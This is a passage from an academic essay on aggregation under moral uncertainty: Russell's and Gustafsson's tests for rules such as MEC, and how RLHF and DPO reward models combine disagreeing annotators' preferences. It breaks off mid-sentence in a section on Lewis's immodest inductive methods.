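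Rita gives equal credence to two theories. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. Under a risk-averse theory, its value is the worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. That comes to 0 + 96 × (1/2)², or 24, so under this theory she should pass. Before deciding, Rita can ask an oracle for free which theory is correct.

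| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling, even though asking seems obviously sensible. Expected utility theory values asking at only 40 because there is an even chance that the oracle will name the other theory, in which case Rita will pass. On the risk-averse theory, asking is worse because it adds uncertainty about whether she will gamble to the existing uncertainty about the coin toss.

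If every theory Rita considers possible ranks gambling above asking, any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must do the same. Such rules include MEC, My Favourite Theory and the Borda count. So anyone who thinks Rita should ask the oracle must reject the Pareto condition in its usual form, even though it is one of the least controversial conditions in the subject.

Russell proposes to keep the idea behind the condition but change what the rule combines. We have little reason to care how expected utility theory evaluates cases in which it is false. A rule can instead use the value each theory gives an option, assuming that theory is correct. If expected utility theory is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, asking leads her to pass, which is worth 32. The average is 40, compared with 36 for gambling and 32 for passing, so she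 should ask.

This test can do more than Koray's, because it gives a reason to revise MEC that does not depend on which other rules are available. It also limits the form of a rule. Russell shows that if partial information about which theory is correct is also always worth having, the rule must score each option by adding up one number from each theory, and each theory's numbers must rank the options as that theory does. Many sets of numbers meet this requirement, so the test does not settle the exchange rates between theories, just as Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the weights on different people.

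The principle behind the test also conflicts with a similar principle about ordinary facts. Russell's second character, Rico, can pass and receive a guaranteed 23 units, or take a gamble. The gamble also pays 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the payoff depends on two coin tosses: 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first toss lands tails. Before the tosses, the gamble is worth 22 under the risk-averse theory, so Rico should pass.

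Suppose he can look at the first coin before choosing. On the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 24 if the coin lands heads and 32 if it lands tails. Both are above 23, and expected utility theory ranks gambling and passing equally, so he would gamble either way. Looking therefore amounts to choosing the gamble, which he currently thinks is worse than passing. So he should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

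Russell proves that the conflict is general. Someone who gives any credence to theories like the risk-averse one cannot always value both ordinary information and information about which theory is correct. She must decide which kind she is sometimes prepared to refuse.

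## How AI systems trained on human judgements settle these choices

Developers who build an AI system for millions of people have to combine what those people want, even if they would rather let those people decide how. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

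Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled one among 60%, so by agreement he did not mean a majority vote. To weigh preferences this way, the AI would have to compare their strength across people, so somebody would have to give it a rule for making that comparison or a way of finding one.

Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the designers of any such system must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Those with standing might include future generations or animals. Baum thinks designers must make all three decisions in the initial design and cannot leave them to the AI. An AI cannot poll people about who should have standing without already knowing whom to poll. If it asks only adults alive today,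 they could vote to ignore future generations.

The same regress arises when people vote on voting rules. It shows that designers need a starting point, but not that each starting point leads to a different result. A bad rule for the AI is also less dangerous if people can amend it later. Still, Baum is right that designers who consult the public have to make these decisions. He and the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik argued in 2025 that social aggregation moves moral choices elsewhere instead of removing them. A company that surveys the public about how its AI should behave makes moral choices when it decides whom to survey and how to combine the answers.

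Vincent Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They argue that social choice theorists are well placed to help because they have long studied how to combine conflicting views. The two positions are compatible, because developers can learn from social choice theory that a rule ignores how strongly people feel and still have to decide whether that matters.

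### How a reward model counts votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores each answer, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers more often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this procedure does when annotators disagree.

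Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

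This looks like statistics, but it is also a voting rule. To see which one, suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the others. Raising y's score slightly improves the fit if y wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if y wins less often. At the best fit, the two rates must therefore match for every answer:

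average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z).

Here z ranges over the pool of answers that developers use for comparisons. The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that y wins, which is its Borda score rescaled. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has the higher Borda score. The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

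Suppose the five people in the running example are the annotators and compare each pair of options equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, while B always beats C. The win rates add up to the same Borda scores as before, 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. With C's reward set to 0, the best fit gives A a reward of about 1.24 and B about 1.55, so the reward model ranks B first. It predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, instead of the 60% observed. This is offset by its prediction that A beats C 78% of the time, instead of 60%.

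Many developers clean their data before training by replacing the annotators' individual labels with the majority's verdict, because they regard disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the cleaning changes the winner to A.

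Developers also decide how strongly to push the language model towards high scores. In the standard formulation, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the push. If A, B and C were equally likely before training, a β of 1 gives B a 51% chance and A 38%. With the same annotators and reward model, a β of 5 gives B 82% and A 18%.

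Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the result still depends on the Borda count: with enough data, the higher an answer's Borda score, the more DPO increases its probability relative to the original model.

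### Which answers are in the pool

A Borda score is an average over the pool of answers, so changing the pool can change the ranking. In the running example, A overtakes B once C makes up less than a fifth of the pool.

Shirali and colleagues give an even more sensitive example, with two equally common types of user and three answers. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The first two answers have equal shares of the pool. Raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% makes DPO favour the first answer over the second, although the second has the higher average value, 5 against 4.5. The problem remains even with infinitely many comparisons.

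The contents of the pool are often accidental, because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer and each can enter the pool separately. Suppose the pool contains A, C and four paraphrases of B. C is now only a sixth of the pool, so A comes first, and B loses because it was repeated. The same weakness appeared when a donor listed paying by card and paying by bank transfer as separate options.

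According to Halpern and colleagues, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have found a partial remedy, which is to give less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates in the pool. They prove that adding another near-duplicate then hardly affects the rewards. But developers still have to choose how to measure the similarity between answers. A measure based on wording could treat a polite refusal and a blunt one as different, while one based on meaning might treat them as the same.

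### When everyone agrees

A reward model that can give each answer any score ranks answers as the Borda count does, so it never ranks an answer below one that every annotator thinks is worse. But real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate scores from features that many answers share, which limits the scores they can assign. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features can violate this unanimity condition, even with complete data.

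Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one annotator. She values an answer at half its first feature plus its second. Three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so she values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.005 and ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. The reward model also uses a weighted sum, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. Scoring *a* far above the other two improves the fit much more than putting *b* and *c* in the right order, because *b* and *c* are almost identical. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. That gives *c* a score of about −0.01 and *b* a score of 0, so the model ranks *b* above *c*, even though its only annotator ranked *c* above *b*.

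When several annotators disagree, this can happen even if developers do not limit the weights, because every large score makes some annotators' choices look very improbable, and so the disagreement keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. They also find that unanimity can be restored for weighted sums in an idealised setting where comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the answers in every pair are the same distance apart. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing their comparisons carefully.

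Perfect agreement among thousands of annotators is rare, so the result may matter more when the evaluators are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI, where developers use a list of principles to guide the comparisons. If the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, a violation of unanimity means that the less helpful and more harmful of two answers gets the higher reward. The proofs rely on constructed examples, and how often large reward models fail this way is an empirical question. Using principles doesn't remove the need to aggregate, since Halpern and colleagues note that somebody has to combine people's views about which principles to include and decide what happens when the principles conflict.

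### Different people behind the same data

Suppose developers want the answer with the greatest total welfare. They have two candidates, y and y′. Of the annotators, 40% prefer y by 3.72 units and 60% prefer y′ by 1.5 units, and everyone chooses as the logistic model predicts. The first group chooses y about 97.6% of the time and the second about 18.2% of the time, so y wins

0.4 × 0.976 + 0.6 × 0.182 = 0.50

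of the comparisons. On average, y is better by 0.4 × 3.72 − 0.6 × 1.5, or about 0.59 units.

Swapping the two answers means that 40% prefer y′ by 3.72 and 60% prefer y by 1.5. Each answer still wins half the comparisons, but y′ is now better by 0.59. If each annotator makes one anonymous choice, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that the same difficulty arises for every way of turning value differences into choice probabilities except a linear one.

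Borda scores can favour an answer that has less total welfare than its rivals. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but the highest Borda score, because they win about 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative. Whether this is a fault depends on what developers want. Developers who value broad acceptability might be pleased that nobody gets their least favourite length, although the third type is indifferent between the other two lengths.

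Shirali and colleagues tested whether real preferences produce such conflicts, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible replies as options and divided respondents by political leaning. The third reply won the Borda count, although no group ranked it first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. This is evidence that the rules can conflict on real opinions, but weaker evidence about which rule serves people better, because the values in the average came from a model of how preferences produce choices.

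That average also needs a common unit, which the logistic model supplies without much discussion. One unit is the difference in value between two answers at which a person chooses the better one 73% of the time. If one annotator chooses y 98% of the time and another chooses it 73% of the time, the first counts as having almost four times as much at stake. The first annotator may just be reading more carefully. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way of combining users' values that gives a definite ranking from such data, and they recommend equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But as with Harsanyi's weights, what counts as equal depends on the unit, which here comes from how consistently people choose.

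Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under the logistic model, an annotator can always make the trained system suit her better by choosing her preferred answer more often than the strength of her preference warrants. The advantage disappears if everyone already chooses their preferred answer every time.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Developers who cannot identify the best answer can still ask how bad their choice might be. One measure of this is distortion, which is the welfare of the best available option divided by the welfare of the option the rule selects, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 2 means the rule may achieve only half the possible welfare.

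Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculated distortion for AI training in 2025. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that a number β, the same for everyone, determines how reliably people choose the answer they value more. This β is unrelated to the strength of the push in training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the three found that if developers select the answer with the highest reward, distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most some multiple of β².

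They also found the best guarantee that any method can offer with one comparison per person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give it as

(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 |

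More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because mistakes show how strong a preference is. People who care only slightly about a difference often choose the worse answer, while people who care a lot rarely do. If nobody ever made a mistake, slight and strong preferences would lead to the same choices and could not be told apart.

The worst cases resemble the example with y and y′. Suppose β is 4 and there are many possible answers. One special answer has a value of 1 for 17% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a value of 0 for those 17% and 0.1 for the remaining 83%. Every comparison comes out 50-50, so developers cannot tell which answer is special. Yet the special answer gives an average welfare of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 that any other answer gives.

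This calculation assumes that the 83% have little at stake. Someone who gave each person's preferences the same range, as Lockhart does with moral theories, would multiply the 83%'s 0.1 by ten. The special answer would still average 0.17, but every other answer would average 0.83. The distortion results are mathematically sound, but they measure loss on a scale that someone has to choose first.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best guarantee. It looks for the mixture of answers that does best in pairwise comparisons against its strongest opponent, rather than giving each answer a score. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. If one option beats all the others by majority, it always selects that option, which is A in the running example. Its guarantee limits how bad the worst case can be, but is little evidence of how well it does in a typical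 case. With the valuations used earlier and equal units, B has slightly more total welfare than A, so the method with the better guarantee gives a slightly worse result here.

The case against RLHF has also weakened somewhat. Brodkey and colleagues report that Kazusato Oko and colleagues (2026) studied a version of RLHF that caps the rewards before using them. With this version, if the original model generates both answers in each comparison, distortion grows in proportion to β, as it does under the best possible method, though the constant of proportionality may be larger.

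### Asking annotators more

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a comparison that splits annotators 50-50 when each makes one forced, anonymous choice. The split could mean that half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, that everyone is wavering between the two, or that nobody has a preference and people chose at random because the form required a choice. Developers might want to personalise answers in the first case, ignore the disagreement in the second and ask a better question in the third.

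Asking the same annotator twice shows how much of the disagreement is persistent, because people with firm and opposite views disagree with each other but not with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, is exactly twice the variance in people's underlying tendencies to choose one answer. With a firm 50-50 split, for example, the rates are 50% and 0%. In both of the other cases they are 50% and 50%, so to tell those two cases apart, developers must also let annotators decline to choose.

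Simulations tested rules for choosing the right response to disagreement in three situations that produced matching anonymous data. A rule that used only the anonymous choices did little better than guessing, while one that also used repeated questions and abstentions reliably chose the right response. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated annotators answered independently each time. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make passing whims look like firm views.

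Asking each annotator to choose between y and y′ twice would not show which one the strong minority prefers. In both populations, about 40% of annotators would choose y both times, about 40% would choose y′ both times, and the rest would switch. Asking a third time would help. If the strong minority prefers y, about 38% of annotators would choose y all three times and 33% would choose y′ all three times, and these figures reverse if the strong minority prefers y′. Developers would still have to assume that a more consistent annotator has more at stake.

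Two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover how common each type of preference is, if the comparisons concern different answers and developers know more about the form that preferences take. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, which also require some mild further conditions. Both assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, while Luise Ge and colleagues assume that people always choose the answer they value more. One comparison per annotator is not enough, because developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences.

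This matters for developers who care about more than total welfare. Suppose one answer gives everyone 2 units of utility, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first answer, by 4 to 3 for each pair with one person from each half. Once developers know how common each type is, they can add or multiply. If annotators never make mistakes, though, doubling one person's utilities would not change any of her choices, so developers have to set her scale in some other way.

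Halpern and colleagues also report that Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recovered essentially all the relevant information by asking people to pick the best of three answers, though this too required assumptions about the structure of preferences. Response times may also provide information, since people often decide faster when they care more.

The extra information can be difficult to use. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each annotator's choice with another by the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If developers have a choice from every type of user on every comparison, they can train the model directly towards the highest average value, but only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no such direct method can use the discarded data and still guarantee the right result. To use all the data, developers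 would have to train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more.

### Who gains and who loses

The makeup of the annotator pool also determines whose preferences count. Wojtowicz and colleagues study systems that choose between two options. Like Ge and Chidambaram, they assume that people value options by a weighted sum of features. They prove that if the questions in training and in use have the same distribution, an RLHF system affects each person's average welfare exactly as if it picked a random annotator for each question and copied her choice. Someone who supplies twice as many labels therefore has twice the influence. A company that hires more annotators in one country than another has chosen whose preferences count more, perhaps unintentionally.

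The match holds on average across questions. In the running example, the reward model underestimates how often people choose A over B and overestimates how often they choose A over C, and the errors cancel. The match also requires the system to choose at random, with the probabilities the reward model predicts. If developers make the system select the highest-scoring option every time, it always chooses B.

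Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on real choices about who should receive a donated kidney, where to send donated food, whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident, and which of two answers from a language model is better. They estimated each participant's preferences from that person's own choices, using between 5 and 20 features. The data on language models came from 2,387 annotators, and a program reduced each answer to 15 features. The researchers then calculated how each person would fare under four rules:

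- the rule that maximises total welfare
- ordinary RLHF
- a random dictatorship, in which each person's preferred choices have an equal chance of being followed
- a rule that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum

They measured each person's welfare against a system that chooses between the two options at random. In the language-model data, some annotators did worse than they would have under random choice with each of the first three rules, including the one that maximises total welfare. The fourth rule protected these annotators but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the minimum rose. Most of the loss came from accommodating a few people whose preferences greatly reduced everyone else's welfare when satisfied.

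Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that setting a minimum amounts to using a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Anyone who sets the minimum is therefore choosing the weights indirectly. This may be a better way to choose them, since people can debate whether anyone should do worse than under a coin toss more easily than whether one annotator should count 1.4 times as much as another.

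Random dictatorship can in theory lose almost all the available welfare if a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. It lost only a limited share in these four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what mattered and differed in how much it mattered, so there were few opportunities for such conflicts. These findings depend on estimates of how strongly people feel, which the researchers inferred from choices using the Bradley-Terry model, so participants who chose more consistently again count as having more at stake.

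Brodkey and colleagues could measure welfare more directly, because 3,369 people had rated four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then trained several systems on the comparisons. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the welfare from the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group by the welfare each system achieved, so a higher ratio is worse. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, which learns one policy for the whole population, and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups. Serving all four coffees with equal probability, which requires no learning, gave 1.12, a better result than Nash learning.

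To calculate these ratios, they treated the rescaled ratings as amounts of welfare, which assumes that each step up the scale is an equal gain. If the step from bad to tolerable matters more to people than the step from good to excellent, the same ratings would give different ratios, and possibly a different worst-served group. The ratings also do not show whether a step is worth as much to one person as to another.

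## Whether a rule's own outputs can show that it is wrong

Anyone who uses an aggregation rule for long enough builds up a record of its results. It would be convenient if this record could expose a bad rule, in the way that a run of wrong forecasts exposes a bad forecaster. A short argument concludes that it never can:

1. To find an error in an output, someone must compare the output with a standard.
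2. The standard is either the system's own overall verdict or the verdict of one of its evaluators.
3. The rule produced the overall verdict, so the output is bound to match it.
4. Under almost any rule, each evaluator will sometimes disagree with the result, and nobody can say whether a disagreement is serious enough to be an error without a rule for weighing it.

So no output can show that the rule is wrong.

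In the running example, if the decision-maker uses the Borda count and gets B, T1 ranks that result below A. If she uses My Favourite Theory and gets A, T2 ranks A last. Because the theories have different top options, at least one of them will rank another option above whatever she chooses.

Premise 1 is hard to fault, as long as "output" can mean several outputs taken together. In Condorcet's cycle, none of the three results (A above B, B above C and C above A) is obviously wrong on its own, but they can't all fit into one ranking.

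Premise 3 is true of verdicts that come from the rule, but people also reach verdicts without the rule, such as the intuition that Susan should split the drug. The premise also protects a rule less than it seems to, because a rule's verdicts can conflict with each other. When the donor listed paying by card and paying by bank transfer as separate options, the Borda winner changed from B to her donation. If she thinks the method of payment should make no difference, she can conclude that at least one of those results is wrong, even if she doesn't know which.

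Premise 4 holds when one evaluator disagrees with a rule's output, but not when all of them do. Both theories in the running example rank B above C, so if a rule picked C, we could see the problem without weighing the theories. A reward model fails in the same way if it gives the higher score to an answer that every annotator considers worse.

Premise 2 is the weakest because it leaves out structural standards, such as the Pareto condition, which concern how a rule's outputs fit together or how they relate to all the evaluators at once. A single choice can show that a rule violates the Pareto condition, but some rules look reasonable in every single choice and go wrong only over a series.

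### A plan that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson describes someone who has equal credence in two theories, P and Q. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which one. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6. She will then have to choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other.

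My Favourite Theory tells her to choose the bold option whatever the paper supports, since the theory she then finds more credible ranks it above the safe one by 5 to 4. But she can work out in advance where this leads. Given her credences, if P is true there is a 60% chance that the paper supports P and a 40% chance that it supports Q. Always choosing the bold option is therefore worth

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

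if P is true. By the same calculation it is worth 3.4 if Q is true. She has four possible plans:

| Plan | Expected value if P is true | Expected value if Q is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always safe | 4 | 4 |
| Bold only if the paper supports P | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Bold only if the paper supports Q | 2.8 | 4.6 |

She does not know whether P or Q is true, but she knows that always choosing the safe option is better under both. My Favourite Theory requires her to do the opposite. We don't have to compare P's units with Q's to see this, because each comparison uses values from only one column.

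My Favourite Option, the Borda count, and the equal-range and equal-variance methods all fail in the same way when applied only to the options available at the time, because with two options and two theories, each method picks the option favoured by the more credible theory. A weighted lottery does not solve the problem either. If P and Q bargain over each decision separately, and the disagreement point for each is the option it ranks lower, she will choose the bold option with 60% probability. That is worth 3.64 on both theories, still less than 4.

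Gustafsson thinks the problem affects every method that does not compare stakes between theories. Such a method cannot take into account that the bold option is better by 1 according to one theory and worse by 3 according to the other. It can use only the facts that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see what it could recommend except following the more credible theory.

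Because it may seem odd that the news determines which choice she faces, Gustafsson gives a second version in which a coin toss determines it. The safe option is now worth 6 on both theories. The bold option is worth 7 on P and 1 on Q if the coin lands heads, and 1 on P and 7 on Q if it lands tails. Someone who always follows the more credible theory can expect 5.3 on each theory, while someone who always takes the safe option gets 6.

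These cases count rather directly against the conclusion of the four-premise argument. Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 but gave it up after working out what it would recommend over a series of choices.

The test requires choosing how to calculate expected values. Someone could keep the chance that the paper supports P at one half, even when supposing that P is true. Gustafsson objects that this method would also count against MEC, even if the exchange rate were beyond dispute. Suppose the paper will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.75. The bold option is again worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, but the alternative is now worth 2 and 6. With an exchange rate of 1, MEC recommends the bold option by 4 to 3. If the chances stay at one half, the bold plan is worth 3 on each theory and the alternative 4, so MEC appears to recommend the worse plan. If the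 paper instead has a 75% chance of supporting whichever theory is true, the values are 4 and 3, and the conflict disappears.

Defending a test on the grounds that a favoured rule would otherwise fail it is a little awkward, but there is also an independent reason to prefer Gustafsson's calculation. The agent already thinks that a good argument for P is more likely to turn up if P is true, so she should take this into account when she supposes that P is true.

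### Planning ahead

A supporter of My Favourite Theory could reply that the decision-maker should choose a plan before reading the paper and then keep to it. P ranks "bold only if the paper supports P" first, and Q ranks the reverse first, so neither recommends always choosing the bold option.

Gustafsson has two objections. Suppose the agent starts with very slightly more credence in P and adopts the plan that P ranks highest. If the paper supports Q, she must play safe, as P recommends, even though she now thinks Q is more likely to be true. He considers it unconscientious to ignore moral evidence in this way. She could answer that she did not ignore it, because her plan covered either result. His other objection is harder to answer. If her credences had been different a week earlier, she might have made a different plan then, and nothing explains why a plan made at one of these times,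 rather than the other, should bind her later.

Another reply is to apply the rule to whole plans instead of single options. The Borda count then gives a sensible answer for the four plans in the table, with always playing safe scoring 2, the two mixed plans 1.5 each, and always being bold 1. But what she should do after reading the paper now depends on the choice she would have faced if it had supported the other theory. Gustafsson thinks that options she can no longer reach should be irrelevant. He allows that people who reject consequentialism may find this less convincing, so he stipulates that P and Q are both consequentialist.

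### Fixing the exchange rate once

MEC with a constant exchange rate avoids the problem altogether. Let k be the number of Q's units that equal one of P's. If the paper supports P, the bold option gains 1 unit on P and loses 3 on Q, so MEC recommends it only if

0.6 × k > 0.4 × 3,

which requires k to be above 2. If the paper supports Q, the gain is on Q and the loss on P, so MEC recommends the bold option only if

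0.6 > 0.4 × 3k,

which requires k to be below 0.5. No single k meets both conditions.

This explains why it helps to normalise once over everything the decision-maker might ever face, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends. A person who recalculates k for each menu in effect uses one exchange rate when the paper supports P and a different one when it supports Q. *Statistical normalization methods* describes a similar problem with recalculating k as her beliefs change, which is that she could be required to choose an option knowing that, once she had chosen it, she would wish she had chosen another.

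Gustafsson does not accept this way of fixing k. To avoid difficulties with infinite sets of options, it relies on what the decision-maker believed before she had any evidence, and he finds it implausible that what she ought to do now depends on that. He also points out that the Borda count has no equivalent remedy for infinite sets. An option could have infinitely many others both above and below it, so its score would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. His complaint about variance normalisation is reasonable, but it concerns where the exchange rate comes from rather than the resulting choices, which pass his test.

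### Credences that change with the option

MEC can fail a structural test if the credences vary. *Accounting for Context* gives the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could keep many patients alive if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

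The robot's designers combine act utilitarianism (credence 0.6) with two-level utilitarianism (credence 0.4). Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows established moral rules where they apply and calculates consequences elsewhere. It has a rule about saving the patient but none about the insulin.

| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
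| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Both theories favour the left room. However, the robot has little computing power and is bad at predicting consequences, so the designers multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its valuation depends on such predictions. For the left room, this applies to both theories. Their credences fall to 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling them to add up to 1 restores the original 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, it applies only to act utilitarianism. The credences become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The totals are

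left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61.

MEC therefore sends the robot to the right room, even though all the theories recommend otherwise. *Accounting for Context* proves that this can also happen if designers adjust credences more cautiously, by taking the lowest of the relevant numbers instead of multiplying them.

The paper compares this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within the parts of a data set reverses in the whole, and does not regard it as a fault. In its example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants overall, although four of the six largest departments admitted a larger share of women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

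But that comparison seems to support the Pareto condition. At Berkeley the overall figures were misleading, and the figures for each department gave a better idea of how departments treated women. By analogy, the left room's advantage on each theory should count for more than the totals.

Those totals also have a more basic problem. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's values should change nothing. If the credences were the same for both rooms, this would add the same amount to both totals. But the credences differ, so it adds 6 to the left room's total and only about 1.3 to the right's, and the left room wins by 8.2 to about 3.9. Unless the zero on each theory's scale means something, the robot's choice depends on where the zero happened to be put.

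The designers could treat the robot's poor predictions as uncertainty about the facts. If the blockade may well end soon, the insulin is worth less on both theories, and both might then favour the patient. The robot would go to the right room without violating the Pareto condition.

### Why the tests leave every exchange rate standing

A weighted sum with fixed positive weights cannot violate the Pareto condition. If one option is better than another on every theory, multiplying each difference by a positive weight and adding the results gives a positive total. This is true whether k is 0.001, 1 or a million. It is also true for plans, provided that each theory values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes.

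In the choice between the safe and bold options, the test eliminates only one of the four plans, and the exchange rate k determines which of the other three she should follow. If k is above 2, MEC recommends being bold only if the paper supports P. If k is between 0.5 and 2, it recommends always playing safe, and if k is below 0.5, being bold only if the paper supports Q.

Structural tests can detect when someone changes her exchange rate between decisions. If she uses a k of 3 when the paper supports P and 0.3 when it supports Q, she will always choose the bold option. But the tests cannot show whether she should have used 3 or 0.3 throughout. Russell's test with the oracle has the same limit.

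Gustafsson accepts this but thinks MEC may still be the best approach available, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. He does not think a universal scale of moral value would help. The usual arguments for utilitarianism do not establish how much is at stake on such a scale, so they give no reason to prefer one version of the theory to another that ranks everything the same way but doubles the stakes. The only way he mentions to avoid the problem is that rationality might require people to be certain of one moral theory, but this would not help them find out which one.

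Rules that avoid exchange rates are therefore easier to refute than rules that use them. A person who refuses to compare stakes because every comparison seems arbitrary can end up with a plan that is worse on every theory than some alternative, which cannot happen to someone who picks an exchange rate k at random and keeps to it.

### Methods that recommend themselves

A decision-maker might use her rule to assess itself, much as voters can use a voting rule to choose among voting rules. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis, 1971) examines the same idea for inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence determine degrees of belief. People want an accurate method, but they need some method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since readers would need to know which magazine to trust before they could use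 its rankings to choose one.

Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. Immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether it was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But he thinks a good method must be immodest, so a lack of immodesty is a good reason for distrust. Someone who trusts a method should switch if, by that method's estimate, another is more accurate.

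How much the test excludes depends on the rivals. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose things come in m kinds, and n_i of the n things observed so far are of kind i. The estimated chance that the next thing is of kind i is then

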